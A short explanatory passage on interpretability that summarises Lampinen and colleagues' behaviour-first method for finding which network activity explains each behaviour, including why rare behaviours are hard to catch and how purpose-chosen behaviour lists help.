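Lampinen and colleagues propose working in the opposite direction, by first describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then finding the activity responsible for each part of it. The 64-unit network has two outputs, so the description has two parts. If an analyst who has found only u removes all activity along it, accuracy on h stays at 100%, as it did when the first principal component was dropped. Some activity that the analyst has not yet found must therefore carry h. This reasoning doesn't depend on variance, so it works even if h accounts for a tiny share of the total.

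Nobody can write a full list of a large model's behaviours, because the model might behave differently for any combination of a prompt's properties. Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. If one prompt in a million triggers a behaviour, an analyst needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even with a complete list, the analyst would need a separate set of interventions to test what causes each behaviour, and would have to look for backups and redundant causes every time.

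A partial list of behaviours is still useful if the analyst chooses it for a purpose, such as covering the ways a model might give dangerous advice. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying behaviour in many settings and changing those settings systematically, since a mechanism inactive in one may be essential in another. The analyst can then report which listed behaviours the known features account for and which remain unexplained, though behaviours not on the list remain untested.
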